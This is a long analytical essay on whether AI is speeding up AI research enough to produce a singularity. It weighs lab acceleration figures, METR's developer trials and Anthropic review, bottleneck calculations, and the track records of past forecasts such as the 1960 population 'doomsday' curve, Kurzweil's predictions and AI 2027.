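In *AI as Normal Technology*, which Tawil quotes, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow", taking decades. One of their main reasons is reliability, which includes giving consistent results, coping with small changes in a task and failing in predictable ways. In their tests, nearly two years of rapid progress in capability brought only modest gains in reliability.

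Even rare mistakes can limit how much time AI saves. If an AI is right 99% of the time and nobody knows which 1% is wrong, people may have to check everything. A task that takes a person an hour to do and 15 minutes to check can then become at most four times as fast, however quickly the AI works. Tawil cites self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to become reliable, as an example of the gap between capability and reliability.

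The reply is that AI agents may spread faster than earlier tools because they can do some of the adapting themselves. A factory owner adopting electricity had to rewire the building. An AI that can operate ordinary office software could start work with the same accounts and instructions as a new remote employee. It can also write code to connect itself to a firm's older systems. Tawil notes that AI costs less than people for many tasks and can work around the clock, and that firms have a strong incentive to use it in fields such as law, where top professionals often charge more than $1,000 an hour.

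This reply is more convincing for some kinds of work than for others. An agent can rewrite a program overnight, run the tests and undo any change that fails, but it can't shorten a regulator's investigation of a traffic incident or decide who pays when it gives a customer bad advice. Rothschild and colleagues add that agents make more errors when they have to use systems designed for people. The surveys also fit a mixed picture, since any use of AI has spread much further than its use for regular work.

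### Why uptake is a poor measure of capability

Slow uptake does not prove that AI is improving slowly. Suppose a hospital will let an AI read scans on its own only if it misses fewer than one tumor in 1,000. If the AI goes from missing one in ten to missing one in 900, its miss rate falls by a factor of 90, but the hospital still won't let it read scans alone. If it then improves to one in 1,100, the hospital might use it for every scan. Anyone watching only the hospital's use of AI would see no progress for years and then a sudden leap, although the larger improvement came first.

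Fast adoption doesn't prove that AI is improving quickly either. If developers stopped releasing new models, use could keep growing for years as prices fell, firms reorganized and people learned what the existing models can do. Waymo, for example, can double its rides by opening in more cities with the same software.

Economy-wide averages are also a poor measure of automation in AI research, the work that matters most for a singularity. An intelligence explosion would require AI to take over this research, which employs a tiny share of the workforce at companies that build the technology themselves. These companies could automate most of their research while call centers were still hiring, and national surveys of AI use would barely change.

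## Measurements of whether AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. These figures are more direct evidence about a singularity than benchmark trends or adoption surveys, because they can show whether each stage of progress is shortening the next enough to cause one.

When a laboratory gives its researchers AI agents, the agents may complete more tasks, the researchers may save time, and the laboratory's models may improve faster. Each of these can happen without the next. Most published figures are about tasks, and only a few are about how fast models improve.

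### OpenAI's research agents

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Before June, total agent time had been less than human time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, put the median at $2,400 a day, and the heaviest users reached $23,000, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

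These numbers measure how much researchers use AI, but not how much it helps them. For example, if an agent spends eight hours on a hopeless idea, that still counts as a full workday of use.

The November report also estimates that in October the agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that this covers only delegated tasks. Researchers probably don't delegate work they expect an agent to fail at, so the success rate across all research tasks of that length could be much lower. The figure could also understate progress if researchers delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

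The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI still concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

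### From completed tasks to saved time

An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks may save researchers less than 46% of their time, because they still have to explain each task and check the result. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and explaining and checking take half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task from scratch. The table applies OpenAI's success rates to this example.

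| Agent's success rate | Human hours per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two-to-four-hour tasks, March) | 2.81 | 6% |
| 25% (model-serving code) | 2.75 | 8% |
| 46% (two-to-four-hour tasks, October) | 2.12 | 29% |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.13 | 62% |

Between March and October the success rate doubled, but the time saved rose more than fourfold, because the half hour of explaining and checking had offset most of the benefit in March. Below a success rate of about 17%, using the agent would take more time than it saved. If tasks like these make up 40% of a researcher's work, saving 29% of the time on them lets the researcher do about 13% more in a week.

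Counting code is an even less direct measure. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's production code.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code still needs the same amount of planning and testing, they could at most double their output. To ship eight times as much, they would have had to spend at least seven-eighths of their time coding before AI arrived. More likely, AI has also sped up the other work, or engineers now write code that wasn't worth their time before. In the second case, the extra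 code is worth less than the old code, and research has sped up much less than eightfold.

### Trials with software developers

A randomized trial can directly measure how much time AI saves. In METR's first trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19% longer than when they couldn't. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had done so by 20%.

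The trial is now better evidence about people's judgment than about AI. The AI tools it tested are more than a year out of date, and the developers knew their projects so well that they had less to gain from help than most programmers. But they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even right after doing the work.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published a progress report in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The change from a slowdown in the first trial to a probable speed-up is consistent with the improvement in the tools, but both intervals include zero.

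METR considered the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and not affect the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving is only 14%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and developers who ran several agents at once were hard to time. METR therefore decided to change the trial's design.

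As AI improves, fewer developers will agree to work without it, so this kind of trial will get harder to run when its result matters most. Laboratories have mostly relied on asking their staff how much AI speeds up their work. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also cited its earlier research showing that people estimate such effects badly. On the forum LessWrong, wunan doubts a self-reported median speed-up of 2x for the same reason.

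### Two laboratories with different results

A laboratory can check whether its research as a whole has sped up by comparing how fast its models improve now with how fast they improved before AI did much of the work. Google DeepMind made this comparison in October 2026, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the process. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

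In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is compatible with the steady trend that Google measured. If each advance takes more effort than the last, AI could do a large share of the work and only keep progress from slowing down. Still, the measured trend is better evidence of whether progress is accelerating than a remark in an interview.

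Anthropic's results are different. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. As the earlier discussion of benchmark trends mentioned, they estimated that its models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

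| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last row has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders who see only released models will tend to find less acceleration.

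METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate, rather than twice that rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons for crediting AI. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access could not settle the question.

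Anthropic had a stake in whether the estimate fell above or below 2, because its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has made overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In a public document in August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

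Anthropic may really have sped up more than Google, since it has concentrated on coding agents. The difference could also come partly from how each company measures capability. The figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, is closer to Google's result than the headline figure is.

### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 8 days for the first part and 20 for the second, or 28 in total, so research would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so research could go at most five times as fast.

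| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Starting from the top left, extending AI from 80% to 95% of the work helps more than making it another ten times faster. AI may take over the remaining work too, as in the earlier reply to Thorstad, and laboratories have a growing reason to let it. In the example, the work that AI doesn't speed up rises from 20% of the project's time to 71%, so a tool that halves the time spent on it would save far more than one that makes coding even faster. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to "become the important bottlenecks".

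There is some evidence that the remaining share is shrinking. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Agent use grew in all six between January and August 2026. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix failed experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. However, high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output.

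METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers there described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. A laboratory could therefore automate a large share of its working hours while people still made most of the decisions that determine how good the next model is.

### Limits from computing power

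Researchers also spend time waiting for training runs to finish and for chips to become available. Faster thinking shortens these waits only if it leads to smaller or more efficient runs.

OpenAI's September report contains an accidental experiment on how scarce chips are. On 7 August, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning with models of that class fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%.

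OpenAI's researchers found other uses for nearly all of the freed chips within a week. This is good evidence that they had a backlog of experiments, because many of the chips would probably have stood idle if the company had been short of ideas rather than chips. It doesn't show how much those experiments were worth. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" and says it may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. Its researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but agents may not have been the main reason, since the company had also acquired many more chips.

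Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much these limits matter at Anthropic. She starts from METR's finding that overall progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. Better algorithms must then account for all of the extra speed, so they must be improving more than twice as fast as before. She assumes two to three times as fast. The yearly growth factors from Genewein and colleagues give a similar answer. Algorithms contribute a factor of 3 to the total yearly factor of 11.25. Doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone would require them to improve 34-fold a year, about 3.2 times the old rate on a logarithmic scale.

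Researchers need both labor and experiments to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. With the same chips, researchers would then have to work nine times as fast to make discoveries three times as fast. She also accounts for ideas getting harder to find as research speeds up, and estimates a labor speed-up of very roughly ten times.

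Under this assumption, limited computing power reduces the effect of faster labor but doesn't cap it. Making labor 100 times faster would make discovery ten times faster. If researchers instead had to spend a fifth of every project waiting for experiments, discovery could never become more than five times as fast. The laboratories' data don't yet show which assumption is closer to the truth.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, close to her estimate. This adds little support, because the developers in METR's trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed. A tenfold speed-up in labor is also hard to reconcile with the bottleneck calculation, because it requires AI to speed up at least 90% of the work. Perhaps the parts of model training that AI cannot yet do alone take up little of researchers' time. If not, labor has sped up less than Cotra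 thinks, and more of the acceleration came from something else, such as a period of unusually easy progress.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how closely METR could examine the supply of chips for experiments.

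### Feedback strong enough for a singularity

A single doubling of the pace of progress is compatible with very different futures. Suppose a laboratory's capability index used to rise 20 points every 24 months, and AI then helps it gain the next 20 points in 12 months. The table shows how long each later 20-point gain would take in three cases.

| Gain of 20 points | The pace doubles only once | The pace rises by the same amount each time | The pace doubles each time |
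|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Third | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Fourth | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Fifth | 12 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Time for infinitely many | Infinite | Infinite | 48 months |

The first two gains are the same in all three columns and resemble what METR found at Anthropic. Only the last column reaches a mathematical singularity, where the index becomes infinite, 12 months after the second gain. This column corresponds to returns to research above 1 in the growth models. If each generation of AI took at least some minimum time, the index would not become infinite. In the middle column the index never becomes infinite, but progress could still become too fast for people to control.

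The pace doesn't have to double each time for infinitely many gains to fit into a finite time. If each gain took 95% as long as the one before, the total would be 40 years. Researchers could recognize this kind of feedback only if they saw several equal gains in a row, each taking less time than the one before, without faster growth in the number of chips. Anthropic's data contain only one change of pace, to an estimated 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, so they cannot show whether the pace will keep rising.

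The amount of human work would have to fall too. If people still had to contribute to 88% of code changes, as they do at Google, the time they needed would eventually limit how short each round of improvement could be. OpenAI's success rates would have to rise on the tasks that agents now do worst, and people would have to step in less often on long tasks.

More frequent releases would be a poor sign of feedback, since a company can release models twice as often with half the improvement in each. Benchmarks may also stop measuring progress before the pattern becomes clear. Anthropic's models already answer most questions correctly on a growing number of the company's tests, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. A laboratory that wanted to detect the pattern in the third column early would need harder tests ready in advance, because the third gain in that column takes six months,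 and designing and checking a good set of long tasks can take about as long.

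## Extrapolations and milestone forecasts checked against events

Anthropic's data cover too short a period to show whether a singularity is coming, but a longer record may not settle the question either. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

### The population singularity of 2026

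Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula:

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The growth rate rises with the population, as in other hyperbolic growth, so N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the researchers gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way.

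The researchers also had a reason to expect such growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at feeding and protecting itself, whereas fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and their numbers level off. The fit seemed to confirm this. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

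| Year | Population in the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

The feedback behind the curve broke down within about a decade of publication, but the forecast appeared to hold for much longer. Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then slowed, while the formula required the growth rate to keep rising. Because the population had been ahead of the curve, it took decades to fall behind. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday.

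A good fit to centuries of data is evidence about what drove growth in those centuries. For most of that time, more food meant more surviving children. In the late twentieth century, people in much of the world chose to have fewer children even though they could feed more, and nobody could have predicted this from the 24 estimates. Von Foerster and colleagues did not rule this out, since they predicted infinite population only "if it grows as it has grown" and recommended families of just over two children.

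*1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes the broken feedback as a loop in which more people produced more technology, and better technology supported more people. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers. The growth models of AI research rely on a similar loop, in which better software supplies more AI researchers. This loop is plausible, but so was the one behind the population forecast, which later broke.

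### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil extrapolated from trends in computing instead of population. He argued that computing power per dollar had grown exponentially for a century, across five kinds of hardware, and would therefore keep growing after engineers could no longer shrink transistors.

In 2010 Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) as correct or essentially correct, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates of his accuracy have been much lower. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They judged more than half of the predictions for 2019 clearly wrong, a worse result than for 2009. Graders probably differ partly because of judgment calls, such as how to score a product that exists but that few people use.

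Kurzweil expected technology to push economic growth well above its usual rate. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), compares this forecast with US data for 2002 to 2024 and finds no obvious increase in growth. Real growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. According to FAI, Kurzweil essentially conceded the problem in his 2024 book when he discussed why productivity had not risen as he expected.

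His forecasts for AI itself have held up better. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits extrapolations of computing power with a "surprisingly good track record" and notes that Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Few people at the time expected anything like today's AI so soon. But the record also includes the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction of AGI by 2010, which he later changed to 2040.

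Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045, so nobody can check that forecast yet. He has kept the date but may now expect a smaller change. He used to predict a billionfold increase in intelligence by then, whereas The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes him as expecting people to extend their minds "many millions-fold".

### Quiggin's return to his 2005 review

The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in *Singularity draft review* (2005). Of its arguments, he took only the appeal to computing seriously. If computers improved a thousandfold in twenty years, he thought they could either do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carried on as usual, or take over a growing share of production, which would then improve as fast as computers do.

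Whether spending on computing rises or falls as computing gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant ε, spending is proportional to P^(1 − ε), where P is the price. A thousandfold fall in price raises spending 32-fold if the elasticity is 1.5, but cuts it to 3% of the original if the elasticity is 0.5. Computing's share of the economy stays constant only if the elasticity is exactly 1, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge.

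The knife edge is less sharp over a few decades than its name suggests. The same fall in price only halves spending at an elasticity of 0.9 and only doubles it at 1.1. An economy could therefore stay near its usual growth rate for twenty years, as the US economy did, without an improbable coincidence.

In October 2026, after reading a debate about AI and economic growth, Quiggin (2026) reposted the review in *The Singularity has been postponed*, adding the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The joke does not quite fit Kurzweil, whose date for human-level AI has stayed at 2029, which was 24 years away when Quiggin wrote the review and is now three.

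Quiggin reposted the review in late November with a new introduction. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) considers two outcomes. AI could take over the economy, or it could radically transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. He finds the second a bit more plausible but adds that "no one can tell for sure". His argument is about spending, so it bears more on how widely AI spreads than on how capable it becomes.

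### The milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed recent stage forecast. In its scenario, AI goes from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines four milestones. A superhuman coder matches a company's best coder at AI research tasks, works 30 times as fast and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human researcher. A superhuman AI researcher does the best researcher's whole job, with the same speed and number of copies. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than any person, and artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task.

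Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next with no help from AI and no additional computing power for training. They then estimate how much AI at each milestone would speed up the work. For example, a superhuman coder might make coding about 100 times as fast, but they expect progress to become only five times as fast because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for results.

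| Milestone | Time people would need to reach the next | Speed-up from AI | Median date | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years | 5 times | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 times | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | None | 2,000 times | April 2028 | December 2027 |

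Suppose people would need T years to cross a gap, and AI's speed-up rises exponentially from a to b over the course of that work. The gap then takes this many years:

T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

With the figures in the table, the three gaps take 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months. Each gap would take people about five times as long as the one before, but the average speed-up grows by more than that from one gap to the next. The gaps in the scenario shrink similarly, from five months to three to one.

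The median dates do not follow this pattern, since they are four, four and five months apart. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for how long people would take to close the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Adding several estimates with such long tails gives a median total longer than the sum of their medians. The shrinking gaps in the scenario are therefore one possible outcome of the forecast, not a confident prediction.

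Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* questions how even superintelligent AI could speed up research by a factor of thousands. The schedule depends less on that figure than on the earlier ones. If the speed-up never exceeded a factor of 250, the last gap would still take under five months, but if it never exceeded 25, the last two gaps together would take more than four and a half years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for the order of milestones to vary. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest for AI.

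### The curve behind the first milestone

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two models to predict when the superhuman coder would arrive. One extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in March 2025, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.

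The shrinking doublings add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so under this assumption the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, even without assuming that AI speeds up research. The starting horizon hardly affects the timing. The horizon reaches ten work-years, Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder, after 37 months if it starts at 15 minutes, and only eight months later if it starts at 15 billionths of a second.

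This curve attracted the most criticism. *The practical value of flawed models* calls its weirdness "unjustified", and the writer had reduced the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the model. Lifland and Jurkovic had given two reasons for the curve. Horizons had been doubling faster since 2024, and going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The faster doubling supports a shorter doubling time, but not one that keeps shrinking. The skills argument supports continued shrinking, but nobody had measured whether it is true of AI.

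The AI Futures Project, which the forecasters run, later offered another defense, arguing that the trend must reach infinity because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Even if that is right, it does not establish when this will happen or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The forecasters also disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months, compared with Lifland's ten years. That is an 80-fold difference, or more than six doublings. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, those doublings would take over two years, so two people who agreed about METR's trend could still expect the milestone years apart.

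In May 2025, Lifland revised both models in response to feedback, which moved his medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The forecasters later found a bug in their code that had overstated how much AI would help on the way to the milestone and shifted one model's median by about nine months. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to fully automated coding. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

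### Later dates, then earlier ones

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: Lifland's overall median is 2030, Jurkovic's is 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding: Lifland's overall median is mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding: Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
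| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: all the forecasters consider 2027 likely |

The delay in December 2025 came more from changes to the forecasting model than from new evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project had improved how it represented the automation of research, which moved its median for automated coding three to five years later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier, mainly because new AI models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought automated coding required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

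The November revision followed METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts it five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Among the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

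When a measurement is this surprising, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a real speed-up of this size, and thinks METR's method would report one by mistake 10% of the time. After seeing METR's result, the forecaster should give a 29% chance that the speed-up is real. Lifland and colleagues had other reasons to doubt their model but reached no strong conclusion about why it was wrong.

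Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research is not evidence about the later stages. Some people expect AI to surpass human AI researchers but then improve slowly in other fields, where data are harder to collect. METR's finding gives them no reason to change their minds. The objection seems right, and it applies more to the forecast about white-collar work than to the one about AI research.

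Tadepalli also thinks AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed, because Anthropic may have greatly increased the computing power it uses for experiments. In OpenAI's staff survey, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its members to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up in researchers' work of about 1.3 times, far below what Anthropic's staff report. However, the survey question covered only the gain over GPT-5.2, so the full effect of AI should be larger.

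### How AI 2027 has scored so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July.

The scenario predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

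The scenario's final year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, and from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%. Both calculations assume that the percentage stays constant, although AI speeds up research in the scenario.

The grade also depends on what the grader measures. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario predicted. By November, they and their colleagues thought it was speeding up research more than predicted, although benchmark scores were behind schedule when last graded. The speed-up matters more for the later stages, but it is much harder to measure than a benchmark score. The forecasters are grading their own work, but they publish the individual predictions so others can check them.

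### How often technologies leave their trends

AI 2027 predicts that AI progress will speed up sharply, and the history of other technologies can help show how often that happens. AI Impacts, a research group, examined nearly 40 technological trends and reported in 2020 that ten events had each produced a sudden jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. These events included the first nuclear weapons, which made explosives far more powerful for their weight, and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic.

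Ten events show that large jumps happen, but they do not give the odds for a randomly chosen technology, because AI Impacts looked partly at cases where people had suggested a jump, and some trends had more than one. A jump also need not lead to another. Nuclear weapons greatly increased explosive power, but they did not make it easier to invent something as far beyond them.

Ordinary extrapolation often works reasonably well between jumps. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies by fitting each to earlier data and comparing its predictions with later costs. Assuming that costs would keep falling exponentially worked almost as well as the best formula, which related cost to total past production. Errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead.

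These results support extending a well-measured trend for a few years. They are less helpful for forecasting AGI, which also requires deciding what point on the trend counts as AGI. The forecast also depends on whether AI is compared to computer chips, which suggest steady progress, or to nuclear weapons, which suggest a jump. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are largely philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technology, and only partly about AI.

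### AI milestones that came early

Many recent AI forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded his own predictions and those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The table adds a forecast from Lifland and Kokotajlo's review that predicted faster progress than occurred.

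| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
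| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% by the end of 2025 (forecasting survey) | 81% |

The mathematics forecast now looks wrong by about 28 years. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

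Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, but only slightly. Todd found that a forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

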